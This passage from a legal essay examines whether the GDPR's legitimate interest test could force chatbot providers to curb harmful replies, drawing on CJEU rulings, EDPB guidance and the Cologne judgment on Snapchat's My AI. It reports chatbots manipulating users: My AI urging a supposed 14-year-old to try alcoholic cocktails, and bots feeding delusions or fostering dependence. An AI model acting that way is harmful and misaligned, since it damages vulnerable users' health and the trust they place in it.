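# Whether the GDPR's legitimate interest test can restrain harmful chatbot behaviour

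## The legitimate interest test and the claim made for it

The legitimate interest test is a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. A company that passes the test's three steps may use people's data without asking for their consent. Companies rely on it for purposes such as catching fraud, writing to customers about new products, keeping networks secure and building artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which unites the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, says in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that private companies often rely on legitimate interest when they collect web pages to train generative models.

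The claim is that the test could also restrain a chatbot that harms its users. A chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them. A company that relies on legitimate interest for this, or for training its model on the conversations, has to show that its users' interests do not outweigh its own. If researchers find that the chatbot's replies feed some users' delusions or deepen their dependence on it, the users' interests gain weight. Once they outweigh the company's, the processing becomes unlawful, and the company must either stop it or change how the model behaves.

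Using the test is attractive partly because it requires no new law. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, every member state has an authority to enforce it, and the test is open-ended enough to cover harms that legislators did not foresee. But that openness also gives a company plenty of room to reach the answer it prefers. The test also concerns the use of data, whereas the harm in question comes from what the model writes. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether that harm can count as a consequence of using the data.

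### The rules around the test

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". This includes names, account numbers and whatever a user types to a chatbot while logged in. The person the data relate to is called the data subject. Processing covers practically anything done with data, including collecting, storing, consulting, altering and erasing them. The controller is the company that decides why and how to process the data. For a chatbot, this is normally its provider, the company that runs it.

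Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU under Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it is not absolute. The GDPR's preamble calls for a proportionate balance between data protection and other rights, including freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and Article 6 contains a closed list of six:

- the person's consent
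- necessity for a contract with that person
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interests of the controller or of a third party

A provider that uses the same data for two purposes needs a legal basis for each, but one basis per purpose is enough. This weakens the claim a little, since a provider that fails the legitimate interest test may try one of the other five bases, most obviously consent.

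Article 5 adds principles that apply whichever legal basis the provider chooses. The provider must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for specified purposes, and only as far as those purposes require, which lawyers call data minimisation. Article 5(2) makes the provider responsible for complying and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) repeated in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), a case about a tennis association that sold its members' details. This may be the GDPR's most useful rule for the claim about chatbots. At least on paper, a data protection authority that challenges a provider's legal basis is in a better position than someone who sues over an injury and has to prove that the defendant caused it. The provider has to show the authority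 that it weighed its users' interests properly and that the balance came out in its favour.

Each member state has such an authority, which takes complaints, investigates and can impose fines. National courts hear appeals. A court that is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the CJEU, which interprets the law and returns the case for the national court to decide. Where processing crosses borders, the authorities work through a joint procedure. *Understanding Legitimate Interests Under the GDPR*, an article on the legal site Mondaq, points to a digest the EDPB published in 2026 of decisions on legitimate interest made under that procedure, some favourable to the company and some not.

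The EDPB also issues common guidance, which is not binding, though the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *GDPR* (2024), describes it as widely followed. The EDPB published a draft of its guidance on this test, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), for comment in October 2024, and adopted the final text, version 2.0 of *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. The three steps did not change, but several details did, mostly to the advantage of companies. Both versions warn that legitimate interest is neither a last resort nor something to choose automatically because it looks less demanding than the other bases. A company should work through all three steps, and write down its reasoning, before it starts processing.

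### Step one: a legitimate interest

An interest is the benefit a company hopes to gain, and it is broader than the purpose for which the company handles the data. For example, a shop has an interest in promoting its products, and it processes addresses for the purpose of direct marketing to serve that interest.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective" in the wording of the final EDPB guidelines. The EDPB's draft has an example of each failure. A firm that wants to email its customers about electronic cigarettes has no lawful interest, because EU law generally prohibits such promotion. A neighbourhood watch that wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society" has not explained which safety problem the cameras address. A newspaper that builds a database of lapsed subscribers in case it launches a magazine has only a hypothetical interest,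 because it has no plan to launch one.

The tennis case was largely about how much this step excludes. In June 2018 the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association (KNLTB) sold data about its members to two sponsors. A sports retailer received names and addresses to post a leaflet of special offers. The Dutch lottery organisation, the country's largest provider of gambling, also received dates of birth, telephone numbers, email addresses and club names, and passed the data to call centres for a telephone campaign. Some members complained. The Dutch data protection authority found that the association had neither consent nor any other legal basis, and fined it €525,000 in December 2019.

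Before the Amsterdam district court, the authority argued that only interests which the law itself recognises can be legitimate. The association answered that any interest will do unless the law forbids it, and said that its own lay in a closer bond with its members and in cheaper tennis for them. On this point the CJEU came down close to the association's side. A wide range of interests can qualify, the law need not provide for them, and a purely commercial interest can be among them so long as it is lawful. (The judgment came in October 2024, almost five years after the fine, and it still left the Amsterdam court to decide whether the association had passed the test.)

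After that ruling, the first step is unlikely to stop many chatbot providers. The CJEU had already accepted in an earlier case, about Facebook, that a company's interest in improving its product may be legitimate, and a provider that trains on conversations to make a better chatbot can argue much the same. But the e-cigarette example suggests that if another law prohibits what a company is trying to do, its interest is not lawful and the test ends at the first step. A ban on a particular chatbot practice in another law could therefore also make a provider fail the GDPR test.

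### Step two: necessity

The processing must be necessary for the interest, not just useful. A company may not rely on legitimate interest if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. The CJEU reads this condition together with data minimisation and has required companies to process data only so far as is "strictly necessary".

The CJEU suggested that the tennis association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their details to go to sponsors for marketing. Members would have kept control of their data, and the association might have served its interest equally well, though the Court left the Amsterdam judges to check that last point. The Court made this suggestion only about the sale of members' details for marketing, where asking is easy and the seller loses little if a member refuses. Applied to all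 processing, the same reasoning would leave almost no room for the legitimate interest basis, because a company can nearly always ask first.

In the AI setting, necessity tends to be about how much data is used and what kind. For web scraping, the EDPB recommends measures such as considering synthetic data in place of personal data, setting precise criteria for what to collect, filtering out certain categories of data and excluding whole websites. A provider could take all these measures without changing how its model talks to lonely or delusional users.

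The necessity step could perhaps be read more ambitiously. The Court's formula refers to means less restrictive of people's "fundamental rights and freedoms", with privacy and data protection as the leading examples, and the EDPB's draft acknowledges that the second and third steps sometimes merge. One could argue that a provider has a less restrictive means available if it can reach the same commercial end with a better-behaved model. But neither the tennis ruling nor the Facebook ruling applies necessity in this way, and harm from replies fits much more naturally in the third step.

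### Step three: the balance

The third step, the balancing test, weighs the provider's interest against the data subjects' interests, rights and freedoms. If theirs weigh more, the provider cannot use this legal basis. The result depends on the circumstances of each case. The EDPB's draft describes the aim as avoiding a disproportionate impact, so the provider does not have to avoid every effect on people.

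Article 6(1)(f) requires data subjects' "interests" to be weighed as well as their fundamental rights, and the EDPB's draft interprets "interests" broadly, to include any financial, social or personal interest that the processing may affect. Under the draft, the impact on data subjects depends on the nature of the data, the context and the consequences. Sensitive data such as health details, which need a separate exception under Article 9, weigh more than a job title. The context includes the scale of the processing, the provider's position towards the data subject, and whether that person is vulnerable. The consequences range from financial loss, discrimination and damage to reputation to risks to "physical and mental integrity", and the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models also mentions mental health.

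The CJEU considered a consequence of this sort in the tennis case. It told the Amsterdam court to take into account that one buyer of the data sold games of chance, and that its marketing might expose members to the risk of gambling addiction. This matters for the chatbot argument because addiction is a later harm that may result from what someone else does with a telephone number, rather than a privacy harm in the narrow sense. The Court did not ask for proof that any member had started gambling. But its wording was cautious. It said the processing "could" have harmful effects "in certain circumstances", and this was one of several considerations for the Amsterdam court to weigh. The case is a precedent for including such a harm in the balancing test, but it gives little guidance on how much weight the harm should have.

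#### What people can reasonably expect

The balance also depends on what data subjects could reasonably expect when the company collected their data. According to recital 47 of the GDPR's preamble, people's interests may override the company's in particular where they would not reasonably expect the processing. For the tennis players, the question was whether someone who joins a local club could foresee that the national federation would sell their details to sponsors.

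Under the EDPB's draft, neither common industry practice nor a privacy notice is enough to show that people expect a use of their data, though leaving them uninformed can add to their surprise. The relationship between the company and the people affected, the nature of the service, and those people's age and knowledge matter more. The company may normally consider an average data subject, but it should not do so where the processing is likely to affect groups with different characteristics. That exception could matter a good deal for a chatbot whose users include teenagers or people in a mental health crisis.

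The ruling that relied most on expectations is Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt, case C-252/21. Meta collected data about Facebook's users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, linked the data to their Facebook accounts and used it, among other things, to personalise advertising. The German competition authority acted against this in 2019. The CJEU's Grand Chamber, a larger bench, ruled on the dispute on 4 July 2023, according to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, the case record of the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

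On advertising, however, the Court held that users of a social network, even a free one, cannot reasonably expect the operator to personalise advertising with their data unless they consent. Their interests override the operator's, so Facebook could not rely on legitimate interest for this, even though personalised advertising funded the service. The Court also pointed to the extent of the processing, which covered a large part of people's online activity and could make them feel that their private life was being continuously watched.

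The Court was more tentative about product improvement. It accepted that the interest might be legitimate, but thought it "doubtful" that it could override the users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its significant impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it, and "particularly" where the user is a child. It left the final assessment to the German court. Article 6(1)(f) itself also singles out children, ending with the words "in particular where the data subject is a child".

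This passage is the part of the ruling closest to what a chatbot provider does when it trains on conversations, and the doubt about children looks promising for the claim. But Facebook's users had no reason to think that a shop's website was sending Meta data about them, whereas chatbot users know that their messages go to the company that answers them, even if few think of those messages being used for training. The harms also differ, because the Court was concerned about tracking, and nobody in the case argued that Facebook's posts or advertisements had made users ill.

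#### Safeguards, and who has the last word

If the balance goes against a provider, it can add mitigating measures, which are safeguards to reduce the impact, and weigh the interests again. In principle, the test could therefore change a model's behaviour without an order from an authority. If the problem is how the chatbot responds to a user in distress, changing those responses is an obvious candidate for a mitigating measure, and the provider has its own reason to make the change.

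Under the 2024 draft, measures that the GDPR already requires did not count in a company's favour, since the EDPB assumed that any company doing the balancing was already complying with them. A company had to go further, for instance by deleting data on request where it had no duty to do so. The final version is less strict. The lawyer Wery (2026) reports in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the balancing now includes safeguards the GDPR already imposes, as well as the benefits of the processing. The change also shows in the summary, where the draft's "additional safeguards" became "(additional) measures". For a chatbot provider, this means that encryption, short storage periods and a clear privacy notice may all count in its favour, although none of them makes a conversation safer. The provider can also point to the users whom the chatbot helps.

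Wery points to another change, which may matter more. Under the final guidelines, authorities should not unduly replace a controller's assessment with their own where the controller has acted reasonably. He considers it unsettled how far an authority may go when the company has a margin of appreciation. The burden of proof has not changed. But a provider with a documented assessment, some supporting research and a list of safeguards now has a better argument that a regulator should not intervene, and this matters most where experts disagree about the harm.

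According to Wery, the final version also recognises that some legitimate interests weigh more than others. This can support the claim, because an interest in keeping users talking longer may weigh less than an interest in security, even if both are legitimate.

### The right to object

When a provider relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 gives data subjects a right to object that they do not have when it relies on consent or contract. They may object at any time "on grounds relating to [their] particular situation", and the provider must then stop processing their data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests.

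A provider must meet a higher standard to reject an objection than to pass the balancing test. According to the EDPB's draft, it cannot answer an objection by showing that its original assessment was correct. It must consider the particular person's situation and show grounds that are essential to the provider, such as protecting its systems from serious immediate harm. A business advantage alone would not necessarily be enough. An objection is still valid if the person gives little detail about their situation, though the provider may ask for more. If the objection succeeds, the person can generally also have the data erased. A company cannot refuse an objection to direct marketing on any grounds.

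Someone harmed by a chatbot seems well placed to use this right, because a breakdown or a period of dependence is a highly particular situation. But an objection only makes the provider stop using that person's data, perhaps by leaving their conversations out of the next training run or by closing the account. Everyone else keeps using the same model. An objection can protect a user who already knows that something is wrong, but many of the people at issue here do not. Changing the model for all users requires going back to the balancing test and showing that the processing as a whole fails it.

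### Five links

The claim has five steps, and the test can force a change in what a chatbot writes only if all of them hold. The following sections examine them in order.

1. The test applies to the processing. Somewhere in the training or running of the chatbot, the provider has to be relying on legitimate interest. If it relies on consent or on its contract with the user, there is no balance to tip, though it must still satisfy the rest of the GDPR.
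2. Harm from replies counts. The gambling remark in the tennis case is encouraging, but there the harm would have come from passing on people's data, and with a chatbot it comes from text that a model generates.
3. The evidence is strong enough. The provider bears the burden of proof, but an authority still needs something solid to set against a reasonable-looking assessment, and the final guidelines have probably raised that requirement.
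4. An authority or court acts on it. Each of them has limited time and a choice of easier grounds, such as a missing privacy notice or the lack of any age check.
5. The order changes the model's behaviour. An authority that finds the processing unlawful can tell a company to stop using certain data. The company might comply by deleting the data, by asking for consent or by leaving the country, and in none of these cases does it have to alter a single reply.

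## Which chatbot processing the test applies to

A chatbot involves at least half a dozen uses of personal data, and a provider may rely on legitimate interest for some of them and not others. Whether the test can restrain harmful behaviour depends mostly on whether the provider relies on legitimate interest for the uses that lead to the harm.

The provider first uses personal data to train the model, before anyone chats with it. The training text is huge, and much of it is collected from public websites by automated programs (web scraping). It includes personal data about people who may never have used a chatbot. Many providers also train on their users' chats. In both cases, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes.

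When a user sends a message, the provider feeds it and the earlier conversation to the model, which generates a reply. A memory feature adds details from previous chats, such as the user's job, partner or illness, so that the reply fits the person. The provider may also scan the conversation for abuse or signs of danger, and some providers now use conversations to choose advertisements.

Generating replies and storing memories are the kinds of processing most directly linked to harm. A model that plays along with a user's delusion is processing what that user has just typed, and memory can carry the delusion into the next conversation. Training on chats has a less direct link, although it may affect how the model treats everyone. Processing scraped text or using data for advertising has an even weaker link.

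### The legal bases providers claim

The 24 August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has a table that gives a legal basis for each purpose of processing. The policy covers people who use ChatGPT as individuals in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers the chatbot Claude, describes its legal bases in more general terms. Meta and Snap have had to state their legal bases in court. In 2025, the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW tried to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Snap defended the same basis for advertising in My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat.

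| Use of data | OpenAI's legal basis | Other providers | Does the balancing test apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on web text | Legitimate interests | Meta: legitimate interests, for public posts on its own services | Yes |
| Training on users' chats | Legitimate interests, with an opt-out | Anthropic: legitimate interests, for improving its products | Yes |
| Producing replies | Contract | Anthropic: contract, or legitimate interests if it has no contract with the person | Usually not |
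| Personalisation | Contract for following a user's own instructions; legitimate interests for suggestions and tailored features | | In part |
| Safety monitoring | Legal obligation, otherwise legitimate interests; vital interests for some alerts | | In part |
| Personalised advertising | Consent | | No |
| Generic advertising, based partly on the current chat | Legitimate interests | Snap: legitimate interests, for advertising it calls contextual | Yes |

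The row on replies matters most to the claim, and it weakens it. If ChatGPT's answers make someone ill, the harm arises in processing that OpenAI bases on its contract with that person, so the balancing test does not apply. The test still applies to training on the person's chats and to some of the personalisation. Memory has no row of its own and presumably falls under personalisation, for which OpenAI claims both contract and legitimate interests, so outsiders can't easily tell which basis covers a particular remembered detail.

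Contract is not always the legal basis for generating replies. Anthropic has stated that it relies on legitimate interests for people with whom it has no contract, such as end users of its commercial services, including employees whose company has bought access. For these people, the balancing test applies to the replies. It also applies to anyone a user writes about, since a contract with the user cannot justify processing data about the user's sister or former partner. But the replies rarely harm those people.

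It also matters which company is the controller. OpenAI's policy does not cover content that it processes for business customers, such as companies that build products on its models. The customer is then normally the controller, and OpenAI acts on its behalf. My AI is built on ChatGPT, but Snap had to defend it in court. An authority applying the test to a companion chatbot might therefore be dealing with a small firm that cannot retrain the model it uses. The firm could still rewrite the model's instructions, filter its replies or switch suppliers.

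### How easily a provider can change its legal basis

If evidence of harm began to weigh against a provider in the balancing test, the provider might switch the legal basis for the processing to contract or consent, since the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves the provider to identify the right basis. How far it can switch depends on the use.

In the Facebook ruling, the CJEU held that a company can rely on contract as its legal basis only if the processing is objectively indispensable to something the contract promises the user. It is not enough that the terms of service mention the processing or that it is useful. Producing replies probably meets this standard, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. Training on chats almost certainly does not, because the user gets the same answer whether or not the provider later trains on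 the conversation, and OpenAI lets users switch such training off.

Memory is harder to place. An assistant can answer most questions without knowing what the user told it last month. But if a company sells a companion chatbot as a friend who remembers you, remembering may be exactly what the user has signed up for. The argument for contract then gets stronger as the product gets more intimate, and so the test may be least available for the chatbots that cause most concern. (A child may not be able to make a binding contract at all, which depends on national law.)

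Consent has stricter formal requirements. The user must give it freely, for a specific purpose and by a clear affirmative act, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Where an online service relies on consent, a parent must agree on behalf of a child under 16, though member states may lower this age to 13. OpenAI relies on consent for personalised advertising. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports that the company updated its European policy in June 2026 so that only users who opt in see these advertisements.

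Consent would be much harder to rely on for training. A provider has no practical way to ask the people who wrote billions of web pages. It could ask its own users, but many would ignore the question or refuse, and if someone later withdrew consent, the provider could not easily remove that person's conversations from a finished model. Providers therefore depend most on legitimate interest for training, and an authority that found against them there would have the most leverage. A provider could still decide to do without its European users' chats.

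Timing also limits a provider's ability to change its legal basis. When it collects people's data, it has to tell them which basis it relies on and, if this is legitimate interest, which interest it is pursuing. In C-394/23, a case about a French railway company that asked its customers for their titles, the CJEU treated informing people of that interest at collection as a condition for relying on legitimate interest. A provider can choose a different basis for data it collects from now on, but it cannot simply change the basis for conversations it already holds. If it wants to rely on consent for those, it has to ask users for it.

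Changing the legal basis does not remove the duty under Article 5 to process data fairly. An authority could argue that a chatbot which exploits a user's distress processes that person's data unfairly, whatever the contract says. Unlike the balancing test, this argument would not require the provider to show that its interest outweighs the user's.

### Anonymous models and identifiable users

The GDPR can also apply to the model itself. A provider might argue that it does not, because the regulation does not cover anonymous information and a trained model is a very large set of numbers with no file on anybody in it. In Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish data protection authority requested in September 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data does not always fall outside the definition of personal data, and that authorities must assess each model individually.

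Some models are clearly not anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model trained on recordings of one person to imitate their voice, and a model designed to answer questions about particular people with personal data from its training set. An ordinary chatbot has neither purpose, but personal data may still remain "absorbed" in its parameters. Researchers have extracted training data from some models, and users sometimes come across it by accident.

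A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. An authority judges both likelihoods by considering all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The provider has to supply the documentation, which may show how it limited the personal data in the training set or how well the model withstands known attacks.

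The EDPB states that when a provider meets these conditions, the GDPR still applies to personal data collected while the model is in use. Anonymity in this sense concerns the people whose data was used to train the model. A user who tells a chatbot about her divorce supplies new personal data, linked to her account, which the provider processes even if the model is anonymous.

The replies are probably personal data too. The CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's written comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a chatbot's reply to someone's account of their marriage relates to that person at least as closely.

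But the EDPB's opinion creates a difficulty for the claim. If a provider trained its model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not, according to the EDPB, affect the lawfulness of what the provider does with users' data afterwards. An authority could not then use its objection to the training to restrict the processing of conversations. It would have to examine the legal basis for that processing separately, and that basis is normally contract.

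A conversation falls outside the GDPR if nothing connects it to an identifiable person. Using a chatbot without an account usually does not remove that connection, since OpenAI, for example, logs IP addresses and device details. The clearest case of a conversation outside the GDPR is one with a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home, because no provider receives the messages and the regulation does not cover what people do with data for purely personal purposes. The legitimate interest test does not apply to these conversations, however badly the model behaves, though it may have applied to the model's training.

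### When users mention their health or sex life

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Neither contract nor legitimate interest is an exception, so passing the balancing test is not enough. For a commercial chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but it is of little use for a private chat. As the EDPB points out, the CJEU requires that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

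People tell chatbots about their illnesses, medication and sex lives without being asked, and the provider cannot know before a message arrives whether it will contain a diagnosis. Under the Facebook ruling, when a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time, the Article 9 prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Chat logs fit that description fairly well. OpenAI's table of legal bases does not name an Article 9 exception for any of its purposes.

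Article 9 is in one respect much stricter than the balancing test. If no exception applies, the processing is unlawful, even if the chatbot is harmless and the provider's interest is excellent. But Article 9 does not take harm into account. Once a user has given valid explicit consent, it permits a chatbot to process their health data even if the chatbot makes them worse. The provider still needs a basis under Article 6, which may or may not be legitimate interest.

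A user in a mental health crisis is especially likely to have typed something sensitive. An authority can therefore often find a breach of Article 9 in the very conversations the claim is about, without considering what the chatbot wrote back. It would be natural for the authority to stop there, and the provider could then remedy the breach with a consent screen.

Article 9 can hinder efforts to protect people. A provider that scans chats for signs of suicidal thoughts is processing health data. OpenAI relies on vital interests as its Article 6 basis when it sends safety alerts about teenagers. But the corresponding exception in Article 9 applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, which probably isn't true of every distressed sixteen-year-old.

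### The Cologne judgment on Snapchat's chatbot

A German court, the Landgericht Köln, applied these rules to a chatbot on 17 September 2026. The case, *33 O 120/24* (2026), was between the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and Snap Group Limited, the London company that contracts with Snapchat's users in Germany. Snapchat is open to anyone aged 13 or over.

Before first using My AI, people had to confirm a notice. It said My AI could use the information they provided to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements. It also warned that harmful or misleading answers could not always be ruled out and that users should not rely on the chatbot's advice. The federation argued that Snap was processing sensitive data, particularly from minors, without explicit consent, and that it had no legal basis under Article 6.

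Snap replied that it was not the controller because its American parent company collected the data. It also claimed a legitimate interest and denied processing any sensitive data. According to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a German blog post that goes through the reasoning, Snap described the advertising as merely contextual. Snap used the text of users' queries to decide whether to show an advertisement in My AI, and which one. It argued that users who disclosed sensitive matters against its advice were forcing the data on it.

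The court rejected all of this. Snap's terms of service gave the company such extensive rights to use the data that it was at least jointly responsible. The judges found nothing in Article 9 or the CJEU's rulings to suggest that a company must intend to obtain sensitive information for Article 9 to apply, so it didn't matter that users had supposedly forced the data on Snap. They thought Snap had indirectly admitted, by making this argument, that it was processing such data.

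The court also examined how Snap presented its chatbot, My AI. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes the court's passage on the opening message, which told users they could ask all kinds of questions. The court took this as encouragement to give My AI personal information. Snap advised against sharing sensitive details but did not prohibit it, and the advice was on a subpage of its privacy and safety pages that the court expected most users never to see. The court added that thirteen-year-olds are less aware of the dangers than adults and so even more likely to share such details.

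The processing was unlawful under Article 9 because Snap had not claimed to have explicit consent and no other exception applied. Snap could not rely on Article 6 instead, but the court considered it in the alternative. It found that clicking "ok" to confirm the notice was not consent. Snap could not rely on legitimate interest either, because it had not told users about the interest when it collected their data, as the French railway case requires. The court also doubted that the balance would favour Snap, given how young its users are.

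That doubt gives the claim some support, since it shows a court considering the age of a chatbot's users. But it was an extra remark on an alternative ground, about advertising. The court did not have to weigh psychological harm, and it is hard to know how it would have treated evidence of such harm.

The order accordingly provides that, in relation to the Snapchat app, Snap may not process data from My AI for advertising without a legal basis in the way the notice described. It also may not obtain consent to advertising through pre-ticked boxes or preselect alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. Rijo (2026) notes in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI* that each prohibition is tied to a particular screenshot. The case took almost three years from the federation's warning letter in October 2023. The court partly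 adopted the reasoning in statements submitted by two German data protection authorities.

Hesse (2026), in *Landgericht Köln*, reports a test in which My AI recommended alcoholic cocktails to a supposed 14-year-old girl and urged her to try them. None of the three prohibitions concerns what the chatbot writes, so Snap could comply fully by removing advertising from My AI, or by asking for valid consent, without changing the cocktail recommendations.

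The judgment was not yet final on 16 October, when Hesse's article appeared. If Snap appeals, the court's reading of Article 9 is an obvious point to challenge. De lege data points out that the problem goes well beyond chatbots. Any free-text field may collect sensitive data, as when a job applicant mentions a disability in a covering letter or a customer describes an illness in a support form. If the Cologne court is right, a great many ordinary businesses need explicit consent for their contact forms. A higher court might want to avoid that result, although the CJEU's case law gives it limited room to do so.

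An appeal would go to the Cologne Higher Regional Court, which has been more lenient. In 2025 it refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), it counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and open to search engines, that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, that users had plenty of time to object or make their posts private, and that the data did not include direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court acknowledged that the training would involve minors and sensitive data, but held that this did not tip the balance because Meta had taken effective measures to reduce the impact. Loschelder's newsletter calls that sentence of the ruling incomprehensible.

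The two rulings can be reconciled, because a private chat with My AI has almost none of the features that helped Meta. Few users would expect their messages to be as open as a public post. But the 2025 ruling suggests that sensitive data do not always prevent a company from relying on legitimate interest, at least for training.

OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for its generic advertisements, which use the context of the current chat. This is close to what Snap said it was doing. If the Cologne reasoning stands, OpenAI would need explicit consent for these advertisements as well, unless it can keep advertising out of every conversation that touches on health, sex or religion.

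### Proposals to change the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling some of this by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would add an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. The balancing test would remain, with its special regard for children, and people would gain an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would let companies process sensitive data when developing or operating AI. They would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, then remove any they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs.

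Article 88c could either weaken or strengthen the claim. It is meant to help AI companies, and a company could cite it as a sign that legislators give its interest considerable weight. But it would also encourage companies to rely on legitimate interest, the only legal basis that requires a balancing test, and it would cover operating a model as well as training it. A provider that relied on legitimate interest to generate replies would make that processing subject to the balancing test, which does not apply now because providers rely on contract.

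The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, said in a joint opinion in February 2026 that Article 88c was unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in suitable cases. They were more sympathetic to an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally, but wanted its scope and safeguards to be clearer.

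The member states have gone further and explicitly opposed adding Article 88c in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The headline is exaggerated, because without the article the law stays as it is, and a company can still use personal data for AI if it passes the ordinary three-step test. The Council, where the member states' governments meet, also cannot decide the matter alone, because the European Parliament has to agree to the same text. Until the two agree on an amendment, Articles 6 and 9 apply in their present form.

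The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a legal basis to it called "recognised legitimate interests". Under this basis, an organisation that processes data for a purpose on a statutory list does not have to carry out a balancing test, though the processing must still be necessary. The list includes national security, responding to emergencies, preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

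Neither training nor running a chatbot is on the list, so British providers that rely on legitimate interest for either still have to do the balancing test. Safeguarding is on the list, and it covers protecting children and adults at risk from physical, mental or emotional harm. A provider that scans teenagers' chats for signs of self-harm could perhaps use the new basis, but it would still need a separate ground for the health data involved. Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulation.

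## Whether harm from a chatbot's replies counts in the balance

A provider that relies on legitimate interest can still argue that the harm comes from what its model writes, not from what the provider does with people's data.

That answer is partly right. The best reading of the law seems to be that harm from a reply counts to the extent that the reply depends on data about the person it harms. Some replies depend on such data entirely and others hardly at all. But no provision of the GDPR states this rule, and much of the support for counting the harm comes from guidance.

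### The case for counting it

Most of the risks that the EDPB describes in Opinion 28/2024 are familiar in data protection, such as people losing control of their data or censoring themselves because they feel watched. The EDPB adds that AI models may also endanger other fundamental rights. A model that recommends "inappropriate content to vulnerable individuals" may put their mental health at risk, and the use of a model may threaten people's physical and mental integrity, which Article 3 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

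The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law, so a user could not normally sue a chatbot company for breaching Article 3. The balancing test still gives that right some force against a private company, because Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR makes the company weigh its own interest against the data subject's fundamental rights.

The provider must also consider the possible consequences of the processing. For this, the EDPB relies on recital 75 of the GDPR's preamble, which describes processing that "could lead to physical, material or non-material damage". Non-material damage is harm other than physical injury or financial loss, such as distress or emotional dependence. The recital dates from 2016, and many of its examples are harms like identity theft and damage to reputation. But it also mentions processing the data of vulnerable people, particularly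 children, and analysing someone's health, interests or behaviour to build a profile.

Besides scale and vulnerability, the EDPB tells authorities to look at whether the provider combines data from several sources, and says that the nature of the model and its intended uses are key to identifying risks. The same reply could therefore weigh more coming from a companion chatbot marketed to lonely people than from a coding assistant.

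The EDPB comes closest to the harm at issue when it tells authorities to consider how likely the consequences are, given the measures the provider has taken. For generative AI, those measures may include controls to limit harmful practices such as deepfakes, chatbots used for disinformation or fraud, and manipulative AI, "in particular where they are anthropomorphic or providing misleading information". A companion chatbot that tells its user how much it missed her fits that description well.

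But the EDPB introduces these examples as ways to prevent misuse. A fraudster who sets up a manipulative bot is misusing someone's model, whereas a companion chatbot that makes its users dependent may be working as its provider intended. The provider could fairly point out that the EDPB had misuse in mind, though it would be odd if harm by design counted for less.

### The wording of Article 6

A provider's lawyer would probably begin with the text of Article 6(1)(f), under which the provider's interest must give way to the data subject's interests or fundamental rights and freedoms "which require protection of personal data". If a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking her medication, she has an interest in her health, but it isn't obvious that this interest requires protection of her personal data.

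In Article 6(1)(f), the clause "which require protection of personal data" may qualify only "fundamental rights and freedoms", not "interests". If so, an authority would do better to present the harm as damage to the user's interest in her health than as a breach of Article 3 of the Charter. But this argument depends on the grammar of one clause, and a court could just as easily read that clause as qualifying both.

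The tennis case supports a better reply. A player's interest in not becoming addicted to gambling is no more obviously about data than a patient's interest in taking her medication, yet the CJEU told the Amsterdam judges to consider it. The lottery's call centres could telephone the player only because the association had sold his number, so protecting his data would have protected him from the calls. An interest could therefore "require protection of personal data" whenever restricting the use of the data would protect that interest. If that is right, the medication case depends on whether restricting the use of the woman's data would have prevented the advice.

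### Processing or product

The same idea helps with the broader objection that the test weighs the processing and leaves the product to other laws. Processing includes using data as well as keeping it, so a provider that deletes every message a second after answering it has still processed the message. This answers the simplest form of the objection, that the reply might have done the same harm if the provider had kept no data.

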